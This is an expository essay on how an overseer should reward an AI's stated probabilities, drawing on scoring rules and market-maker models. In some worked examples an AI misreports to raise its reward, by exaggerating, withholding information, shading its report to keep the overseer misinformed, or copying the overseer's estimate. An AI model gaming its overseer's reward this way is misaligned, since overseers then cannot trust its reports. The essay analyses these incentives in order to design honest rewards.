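# When an Overseer Should Reward an AI for Beliefs It Could Have Updated

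## Stated beliefs, scoring rules and the chance to update

Developers can train an AI to attach probabilities to its claims, such as a 60% chance that a software patch works or a 5% chance that a patient has a given disease. An overseer, the person or system that evaluates the AI's statements and sets its reward, then has to grade those probabilities against what happened. Forecasters have had formulas for this since 1950, but the formulas take a single probability as input. An AI that learns as it goes may have stated several probabilities, or kept one after it had good reason to change it, so the overseer has to choose which belief to grade.

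Suppose an overseer asks an AI how likely a shipment is to arrive by Friday, and the AI says 60%. The AI then sees the overseer's own estimate, 70%, and the shipment arrives on Friday. Should the overseer base the AI's reward on the 60% or the 70%?

One reason to score the 60% is that the AI reached it without help, so it is the best guide to what the AI knew on its own. But suppose the AI moved to 70% after seeing the overseer's figure. That turned out to be the better forecast, and an overseer who wants accurate forecasts will not want to discourage the move, even if the AI only copied the figure. Or perhaps the overseer, who already had the 70%, should reward the AI only for what it added. In that case, an AI that stayed at 60% made a negative contribution, because its forecast was worse than the overseer's.

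After seeing the overseer's 70%, the AI should have believed its posterior, the probability that follows from a prior probability and the evidence seen since. Here the new evidence is the overseer's opinion, so the posterior depends on what that opinion was based on. If the overseer was guessing, the AI should stay at 60%. If the overseer had seen everything the AI had seen and more, the AI should move to 70%. If the two had separate evidence pointing the same way, the posterior can be higher than either number.

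A stated belief is a probability the AI reports, and it may differ from what the AI internally expects. Work on scoring mostly assumes away the question of whether an AI has beliefs in any richer sense. An overseer can choose a reward that the AI cannot expect to increase by misreporting.

### Proper scoring rules

If the overseer rewarded the AI in proportion to the probability it gave to whatever happened, training would teach the AI to exaggerate. An AI that believes an outcome is 60% likely and says so receives 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 on average. If it says 100% instead, it receives 0.6 on average.

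The meteorologist Glenn Brier was the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", according to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, a review of the mathematics. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster can never expect to do better than by reporting its true belief, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Write q for the stated probability, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The two standard examples, written as losses, are:

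Brier loss: (q − y)²

Logarithmic loss: −log q if the event happens, −log(1 − q) if it does not

Why the Brier loss works takes two lines of algebra. Let p be what the AI really believes. With probability p it expects to lose (1 − q)², and with probability 1 − p it expects to lose q². Its expected loss is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The p(1 − p) term measures how uncertain the event is, which the AI can't control. Its report q affects only (q − p)², which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the AI should report p.

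However, the penalty for a small misstatement is small. An AI that believes 60% expects a Brier loss of 0.24 if it says 60%, 0.25 if it says 70% and 0.33 if it says 90%. An overseer who cares about the difference between 60% and 70% on a single question is relying on an expected penalty of 0.01.

The logarithmic loss is harsher than the Brier loss at the extremes. If an AI says 1% and the event happens, its Brier loss is 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, while its logarithmic loss is about 4.6 and would have been infinite if it had said zero. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that the logarithmic score is the negative of the cross-entropy loss that developers use to train large language models. They also stress that the usual guarantee of honesty assumes the prediction does not affect the event.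 This assumption fails when, for example, a forecast of a bank run leads depositors to withdraw their money.

Some authors treat the score as a reward to maximise and others treat it as a penalty to minimise, as Waghmare and Ziegel warn in their review, so readers who go to the literature should check the sign. Below, a score S is a reward, so higher is better, and the corresponding loss is −S.

The word "strictly" also matters. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives the zero–one loss as an example of a rule that is proper but not strictly proper, because the only thing about the forecast that affects the score is which side of 50% it falls on. Under that rule, the AI in the shipment case gets the same score for 60% as for 70%, so it has no reason to update.

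A strictly proper scoring rule makes it best for the AI to report whatever it believes at the moment of reporting. Before the AI saw the overseer's estimate, its honest report was 60%. Afterwards, its honest report may have been different, and the same rule would have made that report the best one to give. The overseer therefore needs another basis for choosing which report to grade.

### Scores that subtract a baseline

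Overseers may not want to reward an AI for telling them what they already know. One remedy is a relative score, which subtracts the score of a baseline, such as the overseer's own estimate, from the score of the AI's report. If the AI cannot influence the baseline, the subtraction doesn't change which report the AI should give, because it still does best by maximising its own score. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) uses this fact to design contests in which honesty is optimal. The paper borrows a scheme from earlier work by Kilgour and Gerchak that gives each forecaster its own score minus the average score of the others.

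Rewarding the size of the difference is very different from rewarding a win. Witkowski and colleagues describe two forecasters competing for a prize that goes to whoever scores better. The first believes an event has a probability of 0.8, and the second believes 0.9. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which it believes has a probability of 0.2. If it instead reports a probability above 0.9, it wins if the event happens, which it believes has a probability of 0.8. People use such strategies in practice. The winner of a 2017 competition to predict American college basketball games described to the organisers modelling the other entrants' likely submissions as well as the games, then searching for the entry most likely to take a prize. An overseer who rewards an AI merely for beating the overseer's estimate is running this kind of contest.

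The economist Robin Hanson turned the relative score into a way of collecting one estimate from many people. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, calls the result a market scoring rule and describes it as a scoring rule that people share in sequence. There is always a current estimate. Anyone may replace it, and whoever does so collects the score of the new estimate and pays the score of the one it replaced:

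payment = S(new estimate, outcome) − S(old estimate, outcome)

With the logarithmic score, an agent who moves the probability of the outcome that occurs from r to q receives b·log(q/r), where b sets the stakes. Suppose an event's estimated probability starts at 50%. One agent moves it to 80%, a second moves it back to 65%, and the event happens. With b = 1 and natural logarithms, the first agent gains log(0.80/0.50) = 0.47 and the second loses 0.21. If the event had not happened, the first would have lost 0.92 and the second would have gained 0.56.

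If the event happens, the 80% cancels and the two payments sum to log(0.65/0.50) = 0.26. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) shows that, for any number of agents, the total payment depends only on the initial and final estimates, so the funder can let everyone revise as often as they like without paying more. Hanson advises the funder to set the initial estimate to its own belief, which minimizes the expected total payment. For an overseer, that means starting at 70%, so an AI that repeats the 70% earns nothing whether or not the event happens.

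The usual argument for honesty carries over if the trader is myopic, meaning that it maximises the reward of the current step and ignores later steps. Chen and Vaughan (2010) state the argument for this case in *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning*. The trader cannot change the old estimate, so it should move the new one to its true belief. A trader that expects another turn may do better by withholding some of its information.

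### Informed traders, noise traders and the market maker

Hanson showed that a market scoring rule behaves exactly like an automated market maker whose prices change with each trade. A market maker quotes prices and trades with everyone, without knowing who is informed. A quote of 70 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if the shipment arrives amounts to an estimate that the shipment has a 70% chance of arriving.

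Some of the people who trade with the market maker are informed traders, who act on private evidence about what an asset is worth. Schoenebeck, Yu and Yu (2021), in *Timely Information from Prediction Markets*, give the example of "courtsiders", people whom gamblers pay to sit at tennis matches and report the score a few seconds ahead of the broadcast. The US Open has ejected twenty of them. Noise traders place orders that carry no information about the asset's value. They may need cash that day, or simply like one of the players. The market maker sees only the orders, and in Hanson's account its main task is to work out what they imply. Buying suggests that the price is probably too low, and selling suggests that it is probably too high. How far the market maker should move the price depends on its estimate of how much of the trading is informed.

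An overseer who estimates 70% and hears an AI say 60% is in a similar position, because the disagreement might reflect evidence the overseer lacks or might be noise. Economists built their models of traders for financial and betting markets, so applying them to an overseer is an analogy, and it is inexact in at least one way. A market maker can't control whether its traders are informed or noisy, but an overseer trains the AI, and the rewards it chooses help determine which kind of trader the AI becomes.

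Researchers have also assigned these roles differently. In Evan Hubinger's proposal *AI safety via market making*, one model acts as the market maker and predicts what a person will end up thinking about a question. A second model acts as the trader and produces arguments that push the person's view away from that prediction. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) applies market making to groups of language-model agents.

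### What "could have updated" can mean

Saying that an AI could have updated a bad forecast can mean four different things. An overseer who wants to be fair, or who just wants better forecasts, should not respond to all four in the same way.

The AI may have had the evidence already and failed to use it. A perfect reasoner's beliefs always reflect everything it has seen, but real systems can fall short of this because reasoning takes computation. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) trains language models to reason before they state a confidence, and it includes a good test of this failure. Each question comes with eight paragraphs of text, and the experimenters had removed none, one or both of the two paragraphs that bear on the answer. A model that reads carefully can notice that relevant information is missing and lower its confidence without receiving new evidence.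 In this case the complaint seems justified, and it seems natural to grade the AI on what it concludes after thinking.

The AI could also have gathered more evidence. In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026) train models on 20 Questions, in which the player must identify a secret word by asking yes-or-no questions. Each answer gives the model evidence it would otherwise lack, and a poor question wastes a turn. Scoring rules encourage gathering evidence, since better information raises the expected score. But gathering evidence takes effort, and the fact that an AI could have learned more does not imply that it should have. Schoenebeck and colleagues analyse agents who pay for a chance at a signal when only the first to report it earns a reward. If that chance rises in proportion to spending, the agents compete away the entire value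 of the information.

The shipment case is a third kind, in which the AI learns by reading someone else's report. Hanson cites the well-known result that ideal Bayesian reasoners who start from the same prior and keep telling each other their beliefs must end up agreeing. He adds that people in conversation reach far less agreement than this. Some scoring theory avoids the issue by assuming immutable beliefs, which means that agents do not change their beliefs when they see other agents' reports.

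That assumption can hide an incentive to misreport. Witkowski and colleagues examine a published mechanism in which other people's reports set the stakes of a forecaster's score, and which rewards honesty if beliefs are immutable. They then suppose that everyone has seen a noisy signal of the truth. One expert's signal is wrong 20% of the time, and three novices' signals are wrong 30% of the time. The novices' reports tend to be higher when the event is going to happen, so the expert's stakes are higher in that case. An expert who believes the event is 80% likely therefore does best to report about 84%. This is true even though the expert never sees the novices' reports, because those reports carry information about the event.

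The chance to read other reports also gives an agent a reason to wait. Schoenebeck and colleagues give an example in which an event has a prior probability of 2% and each agent's signal is wrong one time in five. One positive signal raises the probability to about 8%, and three raise it to about 57%. Under a market scoring rule with a quadratic score, the third report has the highest expected reward, so an agent who expects to be first will hold back. An AI that can choose when to report has the same incentive.

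Finally, the AI can learn from past scores. A score arrives too late to improve the forecast it was given for, but in training it changes the model that makes the next one. Hiding the overseer's 70% until the AI has committed to a forecast may not close this channel. If the overseer then scores the AI relative to its own estimate and shows it the score, an AI that knows its own report and the outcome can work out that estimate. After enough questions, it may learn the overseer's habits well enough to predict the next estimate, so a forecast it makes before seeing that estimate will already include a good guess at it. The overseer's estimate may also come from a learning process. Chen and Vaughan prove that a broad class of automated market makers can be interpreted as learning algorithms that use each trade as a training example.

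### Four answers

Researchers have proposed or tried several rewards that bear on the shipment case. They come down to four.

- The overseer can score a frozen forecast, recording the AI's 60% before any new information arrives and grading that number whatever the AI says later.
- The overseer can score the final belief, letting the AI think, search and read as much as the rules allow and grading only the last probability it states.
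- The overseer can pay the AI for changing the overseer's mind, as Katja Grace suggested in *how to buy a truth from a liar*, a short proposal for hiring an expert whom one does not trust to show all the evidence.
- The overseer can reward improvement in the AI's own belief, as Auzina and colleagues do when they pay a model for each turn on which the probability it assigns to the correct answer goes up.

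An overseer can use more than one reward. Auzina and colleagues' models also earn a reward at the end of the game for naming the word.

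## What models of informed and noise traders imply for rewarding disagreement

When an AI disagrees with its overseer, the overseer has to decide how far to move its own estimate and how much, if at all, to reward the AI. Economists have answered both questions for market makers. The worked examples below apply those answers to an overseer by analogy and are not published results.

### How far a market maker moves after one order

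Market makers sell at a higher price than they buy. Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, show that this gap would exist even if the market maker had no costs and made no profit, because a customer who accepts the selling price may know something the market maker doesn't. The market maker should therefore set its selling price at what it will believe the asset is worth once somebody has agreed to buy, and its buying price at what it will believe once somebody has agreed to sell. Both prices are posteriors worked out in advance, so the market maker does not regret its trades.

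The arithmetic is easiest when a fixed share of traders is informed, which is how *Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity* (2022) presents the model. Take a contract that pays 1 if an event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let the prior be 0.5. Suppose 40% of traders know the outcome, and the other 60% buy or sell at random. If the event is going to happen, all the informed traders buy and so do half the noise traders, so the next order is a purchase with probability 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. If the event isn't going to happen, only noise traders buy, and the probability is 0.3. By Bayes' rule,

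P(event | buy) = (0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.7

By the same calculation, a sell order lowers the estimate to 0.30. The market maker therefore sells at 0.70 and buys at 0.30. If 10% of traders were informed, it would sell at 0.55 and buy at 0.45.

An informed buyer pays 0.70 for a contract worth 1 and gains 0.30. A noise trader pays the same price for a contract worth 0.50 on average, for an average loss of 0.20. With 40% of buyers informed, the market maker breaks even because 0.4 × 0.30 equals 0.6 × 0.20, so the informed traders' profits come from the noise traders' losses.

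Each order adds evidence. A second purchase raises the estimate from 0.70 to about 0.84, while a sale instead would return it to 0.50. Glosten and Milgrom prove that the market maker's and traders' expectations converge as trading continues, as long as buying and selling both remain reasonably common.

The process can also break down when there are too many informed traders and bad prices put off noise traders, because there may then be no quotes at which the market maker breaks even. Trading then stops and tends not to resume, because the trades carried the information. Glosten and Milgrom suggest letting the market maker lose money on some trades and recoup it on others. Das and Magdon-Ismail, in *Adapting to a Market Shock*, computed how a market maker without competitors would do this. When it is very uncertain about the asset's value, it offers better prices than a break-even market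 maker would, accepting early losses to learn faster.

### Noise as cover

In Glosten and Milgrom's model every order is for one unit, so a trader cannot show how strong its information is. *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) lets the informed trader choose the size of its order. In the one-period version, the asset's value v is normally distributed with mean p₀ and standard deviation σᵥ, and one trader knows v. Noise traders place a random total order with mean zero and standard deviation σᵤ. The market maker sees only the sum of all orders and sets the price to the asset's expected value given that sum.

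The informed trader's difficulty is that its own order moves the price. If each unit ordered raises the price by λ, an order of size x has an expected profit of (v − p₀ − λx)x, which is highest at x = (v − p₀)/(2λ). The market maker anticipates this strategy and chooses the λ that makes its price an accurate estimate. Nakamura (2026), in *The Privacy Subsidy*, gives a short derivation of the only value that satisfies both conditions:

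λ = σᵥ / (2σᵤ)

Prices react strongly when the informed trader could know a lot, and weakly when there is a lot of noise.

Suppose σᵥ is $10 and σᵤ is 100 shares, so that λ is 5 cents per share. A trader who knows that the asset is worth $10 more than p₀ buys 100 shares, which raises the price by $5 on average, and expects to make $500. If the noise doubles to 200 shares, λ falls to 2.5 cents. The trader buys 200 shares, the price still rises by $5 on average, and the expected profit doubles to $1,000. Kyle calls the noise "camouflage". More noise makes the trader richer without making the price less accurate, because the trader responds by trading more.

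In both cases the price moves only half of the way to the true value, on average. This follows from how the trader pays. The whole order goes through at the price that prevails after the order has had its effect, so the trader holds back. Under Hanson's market scoring rule, by contrast, a myopic trader moves the estimate all the way to its belief. (Given several rounds, Kyle's trader also spreads its orders out, a form of strategic withholding.)

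Kyle's trader knows the value exactly, which an AI rarely does. *Solvability of the Gaussian Kyle Model with Imperfect Information and Risk Aversion* (Chhaibi, Ekren and Noh, 2025) studies a risk-averse trader who observes the value only with noise. The market maker reacts less to orders when that trader is less certain.

### How far the overseer should move, and what it should pay

Suppose an overseer's estimate is 0.70, and an AI, which can say only "too high" or "too low", says "too high". If the AI knows the answer to 40% of such questions and guesses at random on the rest, the overseer should drop to 0.50. If the AI knows the answer to only 10% of them, the overseer should drop to about 0.66. The overseer needs the AI's track record to tell which case applies.

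Researchers have compared some AI forecasters' track records with market prices. *ForecastGym* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting agents, reports the Brier loss of four models, the market, and mixtures of the two. On the last forecast for each question, the best single model scored 0.217 and the market scored 0.176, where lower is better. A mixture of 20% the models' average and 80% the market price scored 0.179, and an even mixture scored 0.189. On those questions, an overseer who already had the market price would have done slightly better by using it alone than by using either mixture.

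*AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports a more encouraging result for an earlier system. On a benchmark of heavily traded markets, the system was less accurate than the market price, but a regression of outcomes on both the price and the system's forecast showed that the forecast still added information. An overseer can therefore learn from an AI that is less accurate than the overseer.

Glosten and Milgrom's quotes amount to a charge for disagreeing. With a prior of 0.5 and the 40% share, an AI that trades at the quotes gains 0.30 when it knows the answer and loses 0.20 on average when it guesses. If the overseer traded at its old estimate of 0.50, the AI's guesses would break even on average, so it would have no reason to avoid trading when it had nothing to add. A relative Brier score also discourages uninformed disagreement, because an AI that reports q loses (q − m)² in expectation when the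 overseer's estimate m is right.

A competitive market maker has to break even, but an overseer does not. The overseer wants accurate estimates and can accept losses to get them, much as Das and Magdon-Ismail's market maker accepts losses to learn.

Kyle's model suggests that an overseer should avoid scoring the AI against the estimate the overseer holds after listening to it. Suppose the overseer starts at 0.70, moves halfway towards whatever the AI reports, and rewards the AI for beating the revised estimate under the Brier score. The AI believes 0.40. If it reports 0.40, the overseer moves to 0.55, and the AI's expected reward is 0.0225. If it reports 0.50, the overseer moves only to 0.60, and the AI's expected reward rises to 0.03. The AI therefore gains by leaving the overseer further from what the AI believes. The overseer can remove this incentive by fixing the baseline before it listens.

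### When the AI has seen the estimate and still disagrees

An AI that disagrees after seeing the overseer's estimate is claiming that its evidence adds something to the overseer's. A classic theorem gives some reason to be suspicious of such claims when a bet is attached.

*Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (Milgrom and Stokey, 1982) considers traders who have already made every exchange that would benefit them all, who agree on how to interpret evidence, and who don't like risk. Each then receives some private information. A trade is proposed, and it is common knowledge that the trade is feasible and that everyone accepts it, meaning that everyone knows this, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Milgrom and Stokey's no-trade theorem is that everyone must then be indifferent between trading and not trading. Strictly risk-averse traders do not trade at all. Any further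 trade could only be a bet, and another trader's willingness to take the other side of a bet is evidence against your side.

Milgrom and Stokey illustrate the reasoning with two agents, here called A and B, and five possible situations. A wins a dollar from B if an event happens, and B wins a dollar from A if it doesn't.

| Situation | Probability that it arises and the event happens | Probability that it arises and the event doesn't happen | What A learns | What B learns |
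|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose situation 3 arises. A knows that the situation is 3 or 4 and gives the event a probability of two thirds. B knows that it is 2 or 3 and gives the event a probability of one third. Both want to bet. A learns nothing from B's willingness to accept, because B would accept in both situation 3 and situation 4.

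A longer chain of reasoning does help. B would refuse in situation 1, where the event is 80% likely. So if A learns "1 or 2" and B accepts, A can infer that it is situation 2, where A will probably lose, and A should refuse. For similar reasons, B should refuse on learning "4 or 5". The only case left in which both would accept is situation 3, where the event is 50% likely, and anyone even slightly averse to risk would decline that bet.

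An AI that sees 0.70 and answers 0.60 doesn't violate this theorem, because Milgrom and Stokey's traders also hold different beliefs after receiving their private information. They just can't profit from trading with one another. The overseer's reward is also a subsidy rather than a bet the overseer hopes to win. *A Bayesian Market Maker* (Brahma, Chakraborty and colleagues) describes automated market makers in prediction markets similarly, as subsidies that supply the less informed side of the trade that informed traders need.

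Milgrom and Stokey also show that once markets have reopened and prices have adjusted to the traders' information, the change in prices "swamps" each trader's own signal, so a trader who can see the change has no further use for its private information. This would be a reason for an AI to adopt the overseer's estimate, but only after the overseer has taken the AI's evidence into account. The overseer's first estimate can't reflect evidence that only the AI has. If the two still disagree after the overseer has revised its estimate, there must be another reason. They may interpret the evidence differently, one of them may have reasoned badly, the overseer may not trust the AI's report, or the AI may benefit from disagreeing.

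### What copying earns

Suppose the AI has no evidence of its own, and the overseer's forecast of 0.70 is accurate, so that 70% of such events happen. If the AI forecasts 0.50, its Brier loss is 0.25 whatever happens. If it copies the 0.70, its expected loss is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, which is 0.04 lower.

A score relative to the overseer's estimate gives the AI zero for copying that estimate. But it also deducts 0.04 if the AI stays at 0.50, so the incentive to copy is as strong as before. Removing the credit for copying matters when the overseer is choosing between AIs or wants to know whether the AI contributed anything.

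This problem has come up in ForecastBench, a public benchmark that asks language models to forecast and takes some of its questions from prediction markets. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, models see the current market forecast in the benchmark's "Tournament" category but not in its "Baseline" category. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a critique from a forecasting company, points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it saw. *The copier line* (2026), a forum post that examines the benchmark's code, explains that the tournament ranking measures the difficulty of each market question by the market price's own squared error, which makes the ranking on those questions a relative score in practice.

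A model with nothing to add to a good market price should repeat it, so a correlation of 0.994 with the price isn't evidence of bad forecasting. But it also isn't evidence that the model can forecast independently.

### The same signal before and after an update

An AI may also have some evidence, but less than the overseer. Suppose the prior is even, the AI's signal alone supports a probability of 0.60, the overseer's signal alone supports 0.70, and the signals are independent given the outcome. Multiplying the odds of 3 to 2 and 7 to 3 gives 7 to 2, so together the signals support a probability of 7/9, or about 0.78, which is higher than either supports alone.

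If the event's probability is really 7/9, the AI can expect the following from three different reports:

| What the AI reports | Expected Brier loss | Expected score relative to the overseer's 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60, frozen before it saw the 0.70 | 0.204 | −0.026 |
| 0.70, copied | 0.179 | 0 |
| 7/9, its own signal combined with the overseer's | 0.173 | +0.006 |

The AI's signal is the same in every row. The frozen forecast scores badly because the AI didn't have the overseer's evidence, and the relative score compares the forecast with an estimate that used it. A score of −0.026 therefore doesn't show that the AI knew nothing useful, since this AI could have improved the overseer's estimate. The result also holds on average across all cases, including those where the two signals disagree. If the AI's signal is right 60% of the time and the overseer's is right 70% of the time, the frozen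 forecast averages −0.030 and the updated one averages +0.007.

The penalty also depends on the baseline. Against a prior of 0.50, the same frozen belief of 0.60 would have an expected gain of about 0.046.

To interpret an AI's report, an overseer also needs to know when the AI formed its belief, and the trader models make this easy to miss. Suppose the overseer's estimate is 0.70 and the AI reports 0.60, which looks like a sell order. If the AI froze its forecast before seeing the overseer's estimate, the report is evidence for the event, and the overseer should move up to 0.78. If the AI had already taken the overseer's 0.70 fully into account, its own evidence must have pointed the other way (alone, it would have supported about 0.39), and the overseer should move down to 0.60. Scoring theory that assumes immutable beliefs leaves out this distinction.

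The 7/9 figure depends on the signals being independent. If the AI and the overseer had both read the same news article, multiplying the odds would count the article twice.

### Why an AI would look for evidence at all

The example gives the AI its signal without effort. When gathering evidence takes effort, seeing a good estimate weakens the reason to look for more. Grossman and Stiglitz analyze this problem in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*. If market prices revealed everything that informed traders know, anyone could read the information off the price, so nobody would pay to collect it. But if nobody collected it, the price would contain no information and someone could profit by collecting some, so neither situation is stable.

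Their way out is noise. If random changes in supply also move the price, then the price reveals only part of what informed traders know, and the part it hides is what repays their costs. In equilibrium, traders become informed until the advantage of being informed just covers the expense. In the example that Grossman and Stiglitz solve in full, the share of the traders' information that the price fails to reveal is

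1 − ρ² = (e²ᵃᶜ − 1) / n

where ρ is the correlation between the price and that information, c is the cost of becoming informed, a measures aversion to risk, and n is the variance of what a trader can learn divided by the variance of what nobody can learn. The amount of noise doesn't appear in the formula. More noise attracts more informed traders, and the two effects cancel out.

An overseer that shows an AI its estimate before the AI searches for evidence can reduce the AI's incentive to search. With the same signals as before, an AI that starts from an even prior and acquires a signal that is right 60% of the time lowers its expected Brier loss by 0.010. If the AI has already seen the overseer's estimate of 0.70, the same signal lowers its expected loss by only 0.0071. If the effort of searching is equivalent to a loss of 0.008, the AI would search in the first case but not in the second.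 Scoring the AI relative to a baseline doesn't change this, since the baseline is the same whether or not the AI searches.

In the extreme case, an overseer pools the forecasts of many AIs and shows each AI the pooled estimate before it starts work. If the pool already contains everything one more search would find, no single AI gains by searching, but if they all stop searching, the pool contains no information.

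What the overseer rewards also matters. In *The Market Is the Reward*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue that markets with AI participants should reward evidence for what it adds, allowing for its cost and for duplication. In their simulated market, a monitor collected news about contracts. When the sponsor paid the monitor for each report, it filed the same findings repeatedly, and the average number of contracts settled wrongly rose from 0.80 to 2.22 per simulated world. In six further worlds, Claude models traded on behalf of the participants. When the monitor was paid for new evidence, participants represented by the stronger model made 12.5 more per episode than those represented by the weaker one. When it was paid per report, the gap was 2.9, with a margin of error of 3.9.

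### Telling from outcomes who knows more

Everything so far depends on the overseer knowing how well informed the AI is. Can the overseer find this out just by comparing forecasts with outcomes?

*On comparison of experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2017) reviews results showing that, with only one forecaster and no further assumptions, any test that a real expert always passes can also be passed by a charlatan who knows nothing and randomises cleverly. *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (Stewart, 2009) avoids this problem by giving the tester a prior. A likelihood test can then separate informed from uninformed experts with high probability, although it rejects informed experts in cases where the tester would quickly have learned the true probabilities anyway.

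Comparing two forecasters is easier. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) shows that a simple reputation test can identify which of two experts knows the true probabilities, to any desired precision, in a fixed finite time. As Kavaler and Smorodinsky describe the result, the test may fail to pick out the informed expert only if the uninformed one makes nearly the same forecasts.

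The test uses the likelihood ratio. To compute it, the overseer divides the probability one forecaster gave to each question's actual outcome by the probability the other gave it, then multiplies these ratios together. The logarithm of the product is the first forecaster's total logarithmic score minus the second's, so an overseer who keeps a running total of that difference is already carrying out the test.

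Kavaler and Smorodinsky study tests that compare two forecasters and never pick the wrong one when one of them has the correct model. Their own test declares a winner only if the likelihood ratio goes to zero over an infinite sequence of questions. They prove that any test with this guarantee must sometimes be inconclusive. For example, it may never be able to separate two forecasters who differ on a few early questions and agree on all later ones. Their test also ignores any finite run of early forecasts, which suits a forecaster that is still learning.

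Finite samples are a serious limitation. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites an estimate that a moderately noisy forecaster would beat a perfect one 24% of the time in a tournament of 50 questions. The advantage in the central example is even smaller. An AI that correctly combines its weak signal with the overseer's would need about 470 independent questions for its average advantage to reach twice the standard error.

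The overseer also can't tell from outcomes where the information came from. The AI that reports 7/9 will eventually win the comparison with the overseer, and deserves to, because its forecast uses both signals, even though the overseer's signal was the better one. To find out whose evidence was stronger, the overseer has to compare forecasts that each side made without seeing the other's.

Sometimes the overseer doesn't see the relevant outcome either. If it rejects a software patch, it may never learn whether the patch would have worked. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) studies a decision-maker and an adviser who each choose an option, when only the result of the decision-maker's choice becomes known. If they choose at the same time, a rule that averages a score over many rounds can identify the better-informed one. If one sees the other's choice first,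 no such rule works in general. But when one option is safe, with a known result, and the other is risky, a rule can identify the better-informed one if the adviser chooses first.

Even when an overseer can identify the better-informed party, doing so can lead to worse decisions. Babichenko proves that, with two options and simultaneous choices, no scoring rule can identify the better-informed party and guarantee more than half of the benefit that good decisions would have produced. Tossing a coin guarantees half. The benefit is lost because both parties choose in order to win the test. These results concern decisions, and ordinary forecasts whose outcomes the overseer always observes do not have this problem.

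An overseer might instead get the AI to reveal whether it is informed. *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (Barreras and colleagues, 2019) presents a contract that informed experts accept and uninformed experts reject, even when they can be judged on only one outcome. The contract has the experts compete on their forecasts and exploits their uncertainty about what the others know.

### Where an AI differs from a trader

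Noise traders in these models buy and sell at random, so their mistakes tend to cancel out, but an AI's mistakes may not. If its training has left it too confident that software patches work, it will err in the same direction on every patch, and so will every copy of it. Suppose three copies of an AI each place a buy order in the market with 40% informed traders. A market maker who treats them as three separate traders will raise the estimate from 0.50 to 0.93. If the copies share all their evidence and errors, they amount to one trader, and the right estimate is 0.70. Chen and colleagues likewise say that agreement among copies of one agent counts as one source.

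Different models can share errors too. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) studies combinations of language models on 113 questions from a 2025 forecasting tournament, and concludes that the best combinations contain accurate forecasters whose errors don't move together. In *ForecastGym*, averaging four models gave a Brier loss of 0.219, no better than the 0.217 of the best single model.

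Systematic errors do have one advantage over random ones, because an overseer can correct them. If events that the AI gives a 60% chance happen 75% of the time, the overseer can treat its 60% forecasts as 75%.

The trader models also treat each trader as either informed or noise, but the same AI can be well informed about software and know almost nothing about elections. Suppose it knows the answer to 80% of the questions on one subject and to none on another, and the overseer asks equally often about both. The AI is then informed on 40% of questions overall, so an overseer using that single figure would move from 0.50 to 0.70 whenever the AI said "too low". The correct estimates would be 0.90 on the first subject and 0.50 on the second, so using 0.70 for both adds 0.04 to the expected Brier loss on each. Keeping a separate track record for each subject would fix this, although each record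 would contain fewer questions.

Track records also go out of date, because developers retrain and replace models. Brahma and colleagues describe a similar weakness in earlier market-making programs that learned from trades. After settling on a price, they became overconfident and adjusted slowly when the asset's true value jumped. Brahma and colleagues' own market maker therefore uses the orders it receives to infer both the asset's value and whether that value has recently jumped. An overseer could treat a new version of an AI as a possible jump and give less weight to the old version's track record.

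## The case for scoring a forecast fixed in advance

An overseer can stop an AI from copying its estimate by scoring a frozen forecast, which the AI makes before it sees that estimate.

The order matters because the overseer can't easily infer an earlier forecast from a later one. *Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets* (Ghoneim and Williamson, 2012) treats an agent's final belief as a combination of a private signal, which reflects its own reasoning, and a public signal, which reflects other people's influence. In the paper's example, a programmer thinks there is an 80% chance that software will come out in March rather than June. The programmer then hears about technical problems over lunch, sees that an earlier trader put the chance at 40%, and settles on 70%. Without a forecast recorded before lunch, somebody who sees only the 70% can't tell whether the programmer started at 80% or at 50%.

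Freezing also protects the benefit of asking several AIs. Suppose five AIs each have a 70% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent. The majority will be right about 84% of the time. If four of them copy the first, the majority will be right only 70% of the time, and the five matching answers may make the overseer more confident than it should be. Freezing can't remove errors that the AIs share because of their training, but it stops them from copying each other's errors.

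The recorded forecast is also a baseline for judging updates. Suppose an AI moves from 60% to 70% after reading the overseer's estimate. The overseer can check whether moves like that improve the AI's forecasts over many questions, but only if it has the AI's original forecast for each one.

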